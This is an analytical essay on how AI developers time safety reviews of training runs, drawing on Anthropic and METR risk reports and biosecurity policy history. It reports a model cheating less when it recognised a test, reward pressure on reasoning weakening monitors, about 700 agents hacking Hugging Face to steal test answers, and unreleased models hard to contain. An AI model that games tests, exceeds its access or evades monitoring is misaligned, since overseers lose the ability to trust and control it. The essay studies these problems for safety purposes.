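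Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low" because a model that can't replace one junior researcher presumably can't replace the whole research staff. The company acknowledged, however, that Opus 4.6 might be close to matching junior researchers on well-defined tasks.

That inference is sensible if the survey answer is reliable, but METR gave good reasons to doubt that it is. The lowest option was a probability under 50%, so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw no chance, and a 40% chance would not justify "very low". METR suggested adding an option for under 1%. Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

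Five people had initially given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and concluded that they had been considering a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted that person as a no, which METR treated as a significant problem in the original version of its review. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because it had found in its own trials that developers were poor at this.

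METR also objected to the argument itself. Even if full automation is ruled out, AI could still greatly speed up research, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but that kind of evidence only exists after a release, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

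The developers respond to saturation by building harder tests. CoBench leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company has a useful scale again, but perhaps not for long, because Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points and two more improvements of that size would take the score past 85%.

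### August 2026: just under double

Anthropic's next report covered its models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research to "low", with less confidence than before, but found that its models had not met the threshold. It said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

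Anthropic reasoned that models still couldn't replace the research staff, especially the senior ones, and that the biggest recent jump in ability, from the Opus line to Mythos, didn't come from AI doing the research. It also regards a doubling as an early warning rather than the danger itself. It most fears runaway progress in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year.

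METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR were closer on the numbers than their conclusions suggest. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up just below two in the private version of its report and called this more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

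If normal growth is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a speed of 1.97 means about 76-fold growth in a year and a speed of 2 means 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Those speeds would mean 17-fold and 729-fold growth, and 729-fold is not far below the thousandfold growth at the bottom of the range that Anthropic fears most. A steady threefold speed-up isn't runaway progress, but the early warning may come later than readers would expect from the word "doubling".

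The threshold also depends on what caused a speed-up, which is hard to establish. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which shows how much people's sense of their own productivity can differ from the pace of the whole company.

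Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review, saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it didn't want to help other developers go faster. That concern is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

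Anthropic defends imprecise thresholds because it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Instead, it asks developers for a strong overall argument for safety. This is reasonable, given how quickly its February tests had become useless, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic acted on Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the danger from biological weapons. If it had applied the same standard to automated research in August, a central estimate just under two, with a plausible chance of more, would have triggered the stronger review. A separate, lower alert level would have had a similar effect.

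### Getting the model's best performance

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and outsiders are especially prone to it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times the compute ordinary users have. The figure is loose, but a difference near that size could hide a lot of ability. In its autumn assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

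Company staff can underestimate a model too. METR was particularly sceptical that survey respondents could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities when they had barely used it, and the February survey drew partly on staff experience with versions earlier than the final one. Developers also sometimes don't repeat the most informative test on a new model. The February report, for example, gave the biological-weapons trial result for Opus 4 because Anthropic hadn't run the trial on Opus 4.6.

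Developers reply that they try to measure what a model could do under better conditions. Anthropic removed the safeguards for the biological trial, and its survey asked staff to allow for three months of modest improvements in tools. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR about GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured abilities weren't misleading. This kind of disclosure takes little effort and lets an evaluator ask about things that scores don't show. But the evaluator has to trust the answers, so disclosure works better alongside some independent testing with the tools and compute that the company's staff will use.

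### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in the test. In an experiment that thezvi describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any available means, then gave it coding tasks that tempted it to cheat. When the tasks were presented as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour in this evaluation. Presenting the tasks this way made little difference to the model before the extra training.

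Anthropic had deliberately made this model unusual, and the experiment measured honesty rather than ability. The corresponding worry for an output trigger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating.

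Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is candid. Parts of Anthropic's training process accidentally let the reasoning influence the model's reward in about 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview, which gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic believes the mistake substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning, and it has found more cases of this mistake after thinking it had fixed nearly all of them.

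Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic says this only partly undermines its assessments of how models behave. thezvi disagrees, arguing that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. This is a strong objection, since a well-behaved model has little reason to act differently when it recognises a test.

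Automated research may be less vulnerable to this problem than other areas, because staff see the model's research ability in use every day. To hide that ability, a model would have to do poor work for hundreds of staff as well as in the tests, and the company would probably stop using it. Nobody at an AI company sees a model's skill with pathogens in use as regularly, so reviewers of biological risk depend much more on the tests.

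### Changing a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. By its August report, it had reworded two thresholds. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the report, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help such people but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold, which would have been much harder to defend under the old wording.

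The change to the AI research threshold is less clearly a relaxation. The February survey asked about replacing one entry-level researcher, while the July policy refers to replacing the entire research staff, which is far harder. But doubled progress also meets the July threshold, and the policy includes a worked example of this. Without a definition that specific, METR would have had less basis for suggesting that the July models had crossed the threshold.

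Anthropic says it will keep revising its policy as it learns more about models and threats. Some revision is necessary because people wrote the early thresholds before they knew what the models would be like. thezvi accepts this but argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule than they do now, particularly when a model is about to break it. thezvi also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if a model hasn't technically crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

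A company could keep the freedom to revise its thresholds but make that freedom harder to abuse. When it revises a threshold, it could judge any model that already exists or is in training by both the old and new wording, and publish both results. If only the stricter wording triggers a review, the company would still carry out the review, and the looser wording would apply only to models whose training starts later.

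## What can go wrong before the results are reviewed

An output trigger can't take effect until someone has a result to review, however carefully a company words its thresholds. The exposure period is the time between when a model first has a dangerous ability and when reviewers can act on its results. In the bug-fixing example, suppose the model could first break into hardened systems on day 12. Reviewers restricted access on day 30, so the exposure period was 18 days, and staff were using the model for the last nine.

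If the chance of a serious incident is h on each day of exposure, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one incident in T days is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h at 0.1%, an invented figure, P is 1.8% over 18 days, 4.1% over 42 days and 16% over 180 days. While the probabilities are this small, halving h lowers P about as much as halving T, so a company can partly make up for slow reviews with strong containment. The formula leaves out how bad an incident would be and whether anyone could undo it.

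T is hard to measure in real cases. By Delaney and colleagues' dates, Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement, but this isn't exactly the exposure period. The model may have been able to hack before staff began using it, and Anthropic could have restricted it at any point before the announcement if a test had gone badly. Still, the figure suggests that the delays last weeks, which is long enough for several things to go wrong.

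### Theft of the weights

A thief can take a dangerous model as soon as the first dangerous snapshot is saved, which may be well before training ends. Nobody can reverse the theft. Even if the developer deletes its own copy, whoever has the stolen one can train away its refusals and run it without monitoring.

Faster reviews are only of limited help here, because a model can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from those machines to 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes about nine days, which gives security staff a fair chance of noticing it.

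Precautions like this have to be in place before the run starts, when there are no results to justify them. Anthropic has set something of a precedent. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

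According to Delaney and colleagues, however, outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The risk from outside hackers is therefore probably not unusually large while the model is still internal, but a review shortly before release comes too late to decide that it needed better protection during that time than the last model had. The risk may grow if companies hold back models that speed up AI research, since those would be especially attractive to thieves.

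### Agents that act during training and testing

Once a model can act on computers, it can do harm without anyone stealing it. This usually becomes possible during reinforcement learning or in the tests that follow.

The clearest case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities at the time, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI had released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier that month, and another, more capable model was still unreleased.

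According to a chronology by the blogger Willison, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent system had breached some of its systems, without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions and that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data. The full scale became known only in late August, when a METR investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

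The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to the news site Mission Local. A score obtained that way would be worthless, although the break-in at another company is fairly good evidence of the ability being tested. An output trigger would have come too late to prevent the harm, which happened during the evaluation that was supposed to supply the evidence for a review. Testing the models sooner would only have created the danger sooner.

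A victim can lock intruders out and repair its machines, but it can't get back data that they have copied. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the economic damage in this case minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is a guess, and Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the July incident as a freak accident, because Amodei says similar, milder incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

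Monitoring that can stop a run within minutes, without waiting for a committee, shortens the exposure, but it has to cover tests as well as ordinary work. OpenAI already had a fast monitor on its standard internal coding agents before July, according to its answers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. But some other runs had no such monitoring.

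### Staff use before testing is finished

When staff start using a new model for everyday work, it gets access to real code and systems. A company can withdraw the model within minutes if something looks wrong, but cleaning up takes longer because the code it wrote is still there.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", meaning many teams had the model for normal use. The answers below are about each company's flagship model at the time, and come from the 2026 report and the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

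| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After | After |
| Meta | No information | Before |
| xAI | Before | Did not answer the survey |
| Z.ai | Partly before: tests for scheming, situational awareness and cyberattacks | Commissioned no outside tests |
| Anthropic | Gave no timing | Gave no timing |
| Google DeepMind | Gave no timing | Gave no timing |

DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no timing in either round, and neither did Mistral, which joined the survey in 2026. In each round, only one company said that all its outside tests came first, and it was a different company each time. The companies reported these answers themselves, and the answers cover only outside tests, so a company that answered "after" may have done plenty of its own testing beforehand. An answer of "before" also doesn't show how good the tests were. Still, OpenAI's answer didn't change between the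 two rounds, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use begins.

Testing first is only a partial remedy because it can miss concerning behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic later acknowledged that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, in monitored internal use. Reviewers had found it hard to reproduce the long tasks with network access that worried them most.

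The model's good behaviour also increased the potential for harm. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the model seemed so reliable that staff used it broadly, often giving it more access and checking on it less than they had with earlier models. It rarely went wrong, but when it did, it took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so the period of internal use helped Anthropic find and reduce the problem.

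Some evidence about a model comes only from using it. A company can collect that evidence more safely by starting with a few users, narrow permissions and full logging, and widening access only after several weeks without trouble, despite the temptation to do so after a good first week.

### Building the next model

When staff let a model write training code, generate practice tasks or grade another model's answers, its faults can end up in its successor. Delaney and colleagues worry most about deliberate sabotage, by the model or by a person using it, such as poisoning the training data or corrupting the grader. They warn that the effects could compound and be difficult to detect. An accidental error could spread in the same way.

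The company can usually reverse this by going back to a snapshot from before the new model was involved and training again, which is expensive. But it has to know which runs to discard. If the model in the bug-fixing example contributed to 40 runs a day during its nine days of staff use, reviewers would have to check 360 runs, plus every later run that built on one of them. They can find these runs with a database search if the company recorded which model wrote or graded what. Otherwise, the company would have to guess or start again from a much older model.

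A delay before review does more harm when research is faster. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, six weeks of internal use bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier. A review that once came early in work on the successor model may now come near the end. Requiring a wait before a new model may do research would prevent this while the wait lasted.

### Knowledge that a method works

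Researchers can also learn something dangerous from an experiment before anyone reviews its results. Suppose a team discovers a cheap way to make an ordinary coding model far better at hacking. The researchers know it works as soon as the scores rise, perhaps in a small test run that nobody thought worth reviewing. If reviewers later tell them to delete the weights, they will still know the method. Rivals who hear only that such a method exists will know roughly where to look.

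A late review can still slow the spread of a method by stopping publication, limiting the number of staff who see the details and keeping the method out of the company's shared training code. How much this helps depends on how soon someone else would have found the same thing. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Ortutay. On those figures, secrecy delays the spread by months, which is useful mainly if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

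Only an input trigger can prevent the discovery, and only if the plan shows what the team is looking for. If the team finds the method by accident, neither kind of trigger helps.

### When a late review is early enough

However, most models do very little harm before anyone reviews them. A model on an isolated machine, with no tools and no users, poses almost no danger unless someone steals it. Most runs produce models no more capable than ones the company has already reviewed, so no exposure period begins.

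The reply is strongest for harms that need a malicious user. Suppose that one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. We would then expect 0.003 attempts among 3,000 employees and 100 among 100 million members of the public. As Delaney and colleagues point out, staff may have access to versions without the usual refusals, so an employee's attempt would be more likely to succeed. Even if it were a hundred times more likely to succeed, public release would still be more than 300 times as risky as internal use. A review that finishes the day before release would therefore prevent nearly all of the total risk.

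OpenAI took a similar view in late 2025, when it told the Future of Life Institute that only models at its Critical level, or forecast to reach it, needed additional safeguards during development. By the summer of 2026, it said that internal deployment became a meaningful risk at the lower High level for cyberattacks, because a model that could also work alone for long periods might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. The newer position, which came a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, seems right for agents, because they can do harm without a malicious user.

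The reply also assumes that isolation works. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that the strongest unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't describe the tests, so the severity of the failures is hard to judge. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

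Some employees of AI companies want to keep future models inside the companies permanently. That would greatly reduce misuse by the public, but the most capable agents would then be working where outsiders can see the least.

### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have substantially identical text on internal use of AI models, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require a developer's published safety framework to explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework's contents, but developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

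Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for breaking the Act at $1 million per violation.

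The European position is less clear, because the AI Act doesn't specify whether its duties on systemic risk extend to use inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, covers much of what the Act leaves unclear, and it defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories must guard against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

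Regulators could learn from the Californian reports that a company is relying on a dangerous model, but probably too late to do much about it. Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use would fit between two quarterly summaries. The public may still not find out, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts both internal-use and incident reports from public records requests.

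## Weighing false alarms against late alarms

Reviewing more runs before they start would avoid these delays, but most of the runs reviewed would be harmless. A developer therefore has to weigh the harm done by false alarms against the harm done by late ones. Legal economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, usually with accidents in mind.

### Speed limits and lawsuits

A government that wants fewer road deaths can punish speeding or make drivers pay for the accidents they cause. In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), the economist Donald Wittman described this as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs and argued that the choice depends largely on how much each kind of monitoring costs.

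By that standard, input triggers look good for AI, because checking a plan takes much less work than testing a finished model. But speed limits work partly because speed is closely linked to deaths, and nothing in a training plan is linked that closely to danger.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine whether safety rules work better than making people pay for the harm they do: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could afford to pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

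Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their precautions. AI developers know more than governments about their own methods, but before a run they, too, may not know what the model will be able to do. The threat of a lawsuit might encourage them to find out, but they can't act on what nobody knows yet.

The next two conditions favour rules set in advance. Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns, and liability for the kind of agent swarm Amodei fears could bankrupt most developers. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose models had broken in, and someone harmed by a stolen model might never learn where it came from.

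Liability is cheaper to administer than rules, because rules cost something for every run, while courts get involved only after someone is hurt. This difference matters when there are thousands of runs and few are dangerous.

Since some conditions favor review beforehand and others favor review afterwards, it makes sense to use both. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reached the same conclusion for accidents in general, because regulators lack knowledge and companies take too little care when they might escape paying for the harm.

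Unlike a lawsuit, however, a review set off by an output trigger may come before the model has hurt anyone, though only after the model exists. The worries about bankrupt companies and untraceable culprits therefore apply mainly to harm that happens before the review, and a developer needs to know roughly what share of the harm that is.

### A small model of the two triggers

Let s be the share of dangerous runs that the input trigger catches, and t the share that the output trigger catches. Let w be the share of a dangerous run's harm that happens before reviewers can act on its results. Assume for now that all dangerous runs are equally harmful, and that catching one prevents all the harm still to come. Taking the harm with no reviews at all as 1, the harm left over is

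input trigger only: 1 − s

output trigger only: w + (1 − w)(1 − t)

both triggers: (1 − s) × [w + (1 − w)(1 − t)]

An output trigger can't prevent w, the first part of the harm, but it prevents the rest unless the tests fail to flag the model. The formula for using both triggers together is the product of the formulas for each one alone, which is correct only if their errors are independent.

The middle formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − w)t, so the input trigger prevents more harm when

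s > (1 − w)t

Suppose the input trigger catches 60% of dangerous runs and the output trigger catches 90%. All the numbers in this model are invented.

| Share of harm done before review (w) | Left with input trigger | Left with output trigger | Left with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.076 |
| 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The output trigger is much better when reviews are fast, even though it is always late. The two triggers do equally well when a third of the harm comes before the review, and the cruder input trigger does better when more of it does.

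A company shouldn't use one value of w for every risk. In the earlier example of biological misuse, public release was more than 300 times as risky as internal use, so w was about 0.003. An input trigger would have to catch almost 90% of dangerous runs to match the output trigger, which is implausible for abilities that emerge from ordinary training. But for a break-in during a test, like the one at Hugging Face, w is 1, and only precautions taken in advance help. The same company could reasonably rely on tests to guard against biological misuse and on rules about network access to guard against runaway agents.

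The table also shows that if a company already tests its models, adding the input trigger removes another 0.114 of the harm when w is 0.1. When reviews are slower and w is 0.5, it removes another 0.33, nearly three times as much.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the company starts 1,000 runs in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. The input trigger catches 6 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 990 harmless runs, reviewers get about 56 runs, and only about one in nine is dangerous. Any trigger for a rare danger has this problem, which gets worse the rarer the danger is. With one dangerous run in 1,000, the same trigger would produce about 84 reviews for each dangerous run it caught.

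A review takes staff time and can hold up work. If it leaves ten thousand chips idle for three days, at $2 per chip per hour, the delay costs $1.44 million. Fifty-six such delays would cost about $80 million, or roughly $13 million for each dangerous run caught. That would be worth paying if a typical dangerous run ended in the theft of the model, but not if it ended in a minor incident that monitoring would have stopped anyway. Most of this cost is avoidable, because reviewers can read the plan before the chips become free and other jobs can use the chips during the review. Keeping reviewers alert is harder when they find nothing wrong in eight cases out of nine.

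Test results are better evidence, so an output trigger should produce fewer false alarms. If it catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models and flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 19 models, nearly half of them dangerous. But someone has to test all 1,000 models to find those 19, and testing is most of the cost.

A company can save money by testing only the models that an input trigger has flagged, much as some companies use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, but a dangerous run is then stopped only if both triggers flag it. The remaining harm is 1 − s(1 − w)t. With w at 0.1, that is 0.51, compared with 0.19 for testing every model and 0.076 for two triggers that can each stop a run. A compute filter is fine for deciding which models get expensive tests, but the company should give the others at least a cheap one.

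A company can also broaden its input trigger. Suppose that raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 means flagging 20% of harmless runs instead of 5%. Reviewers then get about 150 more runs a year and catch two more dangerous ones, so each extra catch takes about 75 reviews. If the company also tests every model, those two catches prevent 0.038 of the total harm when w is 0.1 and 0.11 when w is 0.5, so a company that can't shorten its exposure period has a much better reason to accept false alarms.

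### Where the model breaks down

Assuming that the two triggers' errors are independent is generous. In the example, the input trigger misses four dangerous runs and the output trigger misses one. If the run that the output trigger misses is always among those four, perhaps because nobody had thought of that danger when writing either rule, the harm left with both triggers rises from 0.076 to 0.13 (with w at 0.1). If it is always among the six that the input trigger catches, the harm falls to 0.04. It therefore helps to choose triggers that fail for different reasons. A list of worrying training data and a test based on the same list will tend to miss the same things.

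Reviews also don't make every flagged run safe. A reviewer who sees the plan for the bug-fixing run on day 0 would probably approve it, so flagging it would achieve nothing. If early reviews prevent half of the harm from the runs they catch, the input trigger prevents 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the total. If late reviews, with better evidence, prevent 90% of the harm still to come, the output trigger prevents 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 even when w is 0.5. The output trigger now prevents more harm than the input trigger in a case where it prevented less before. This is probably the most important correction, because it is easy to count flagged runs and overlook what reviewers did about them.

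The least realistic assumption is that all dangerous runs are equally harmful. Suppose one of the ten would do 91 units of harm and the other nine would do 1 unit each. An input trigger that catches six runs prevents 96% of the harm if the worst one is among them, and 6% if it isn't. The average over many years might look acceptable, but a company may not survive a catastrophe long enough for that average to matter. For irreversible harms, it is sensible to accept more false alarms than averages would justify.

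Nobody knows the true values of s, t and w for any AI company. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, described the same problem in biology, where analysts weighing risks and benefits can't assign the values with confidence. They still supported the analysis, because discussing each variable can improve an experiment's design and safety precautions. The same seems true for AI experiments, since arguing about w, for example, forces a company to find out how long its reviews take.

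### Biology's experience with lists

Biologists have tried reviewing dangerous work both before it starts and after the results are in. In 2001, an Australian laboratory was trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice. The researchers put the gene for interleukin 4, which affects the immune system, into the mousepox virus. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the new virus unexpectedly killed every vaccinated mouse, every mouse without immunity, and 60% of genetically resistant mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same change might help smallpox overcome a vaccine.

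A plan for mouse contraception was unlikely to alarm a security reviewer, and the main American lists of worrying experiments didn't exist yet. Once the mice had died, the researchers knew the method and could only decide whether to share it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes why the Australian government judged publication to be safer. Officials worried that another group might add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

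Later, in 2004, the US National Research Council listed kinds of experiment that deserved extra attention because people could misuse the results. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, developed the idea further, but few scientists took much interest.

The board faced its first big test in the autumn of 2011, when two laboratories submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. They had made the virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The board first recommended publishing the general finding without the details of the mutations. The journals would agree only if someone arranged to share the details with public health officials. In March 2012, the board's members learned that withholding details would trigger export controls and that selective sharing wasn't feasible. The board then had to choose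 between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and it recommended publication, unanimously for one paper and on a split vote for the other.

H5N1 is a much better case for an input trigger than mousepox. The researchers were investigating whether the virus could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen the danger in the plan. By the time the board saw the papers, the laboratories had already made the virus and run the risk of an accident. The model's w was therefore 1 for an accident during those experiments, and the board could affect only later risks.

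The government released a new policy the same month. According to HHS, the US health department, it required review of research that involved any of 15 agents and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. One category covered making vaccines less effective, but the policy would still have missed the 2001 mousepox experiment because the list of agents included highly pathogenic bird flu but not mousepox. A list of known dangers is easy to apply, but it mostly catches repeats of earlier cases.

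Imperiale and Casadevall thought the system was working badly in 2015. Without clear guidance, decisions often fell to journal editors, who usually published the work. One journal did withhold the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin until countermeasures were available.

### How many projects reached a full review

In 2014, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. Under a 2017 framework, a department-level group reviewed the most worrying proposals before they could be funded.

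*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, shows how few projects reached this last stage. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the listed agents. It referred only four projects to the department-level group. The department's review covered enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, and most work on listed agents doesn't involve such pathogens, so the two numbers don't give a hit rate.

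The group did change the projects it reviewed. According to *Research Reviews*, from the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), it approved two influenza projects with changes and found the dangerous parts of the other two unacceptable. NIH funded the rest of one of those two and none of the other. But the approved projects had passed scientific review in 2013, and their funding for this work was released only in 2019, after the pause and the new review.

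These records don't show whether the system missed anything. To estimate s, someone has to look at projects that nobody flagged, and the department publishes too little for outsiders to do that. GAO recommended that the department publish more about the outcomes of its reviews. Outsiders also can't estimate s for an AI company that reports only how many runs it reviewed.

### American policy since 2024

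In May 2024, the US government announced new rules for risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules would send more studies to special review, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal. A year later, President Trump issued an executive order that overrode them and directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread.

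In June 2025, NIH (2025) told grant holders to check all their ongoing work for dangerous gain-of-function research by the end of the month and refused to consider exceptions for research that met the definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged safe. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate and said its principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list.

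The suspensions stopped a lot of research on tuberculosis. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on the disease, counted at least 22 affected awards, many of them basic studies meant to find new targets for drugs and vaccines. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report from September, reported that a total of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, had been suspended and would remain so. Scientists objected that tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

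A broad trigger can be reasonable if it leads to a quick review that clears the harmless cases. NIH's staff had tried something like this when they shortened the list. Without a quick review, every false alarm became an open-ended suspension that held up work for more than a year instead of days.

The current rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, date from 20 July 2026. They replace the 2024 policy and the older ones, and rely on a judgement of risk instead of lists of agents. They ban federal funding for research on biological agents that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, less effective vaccines and the revival of an extinct pathogen.

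This definition combines the two kinds of trigger. Reviewers can use the proposal to check what a project seeks and estimate its risks, but they need results to know what it achieves. Researchers must state in writing whether their plans might meet the definition. If they might, an independent body reviews the proposal before funding, ideally within 90 days. If a project already under way may meet the definition, the lead researcher must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

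These rules would have been more likely to catch the danger in the mousepox experiment. The virus wouldn't need to be on a list, and the policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm to society. A reviewer might still have approved the plan, but the researchers would have had to stop and report when the vaccinated mice died, although by then they would already have known the method.

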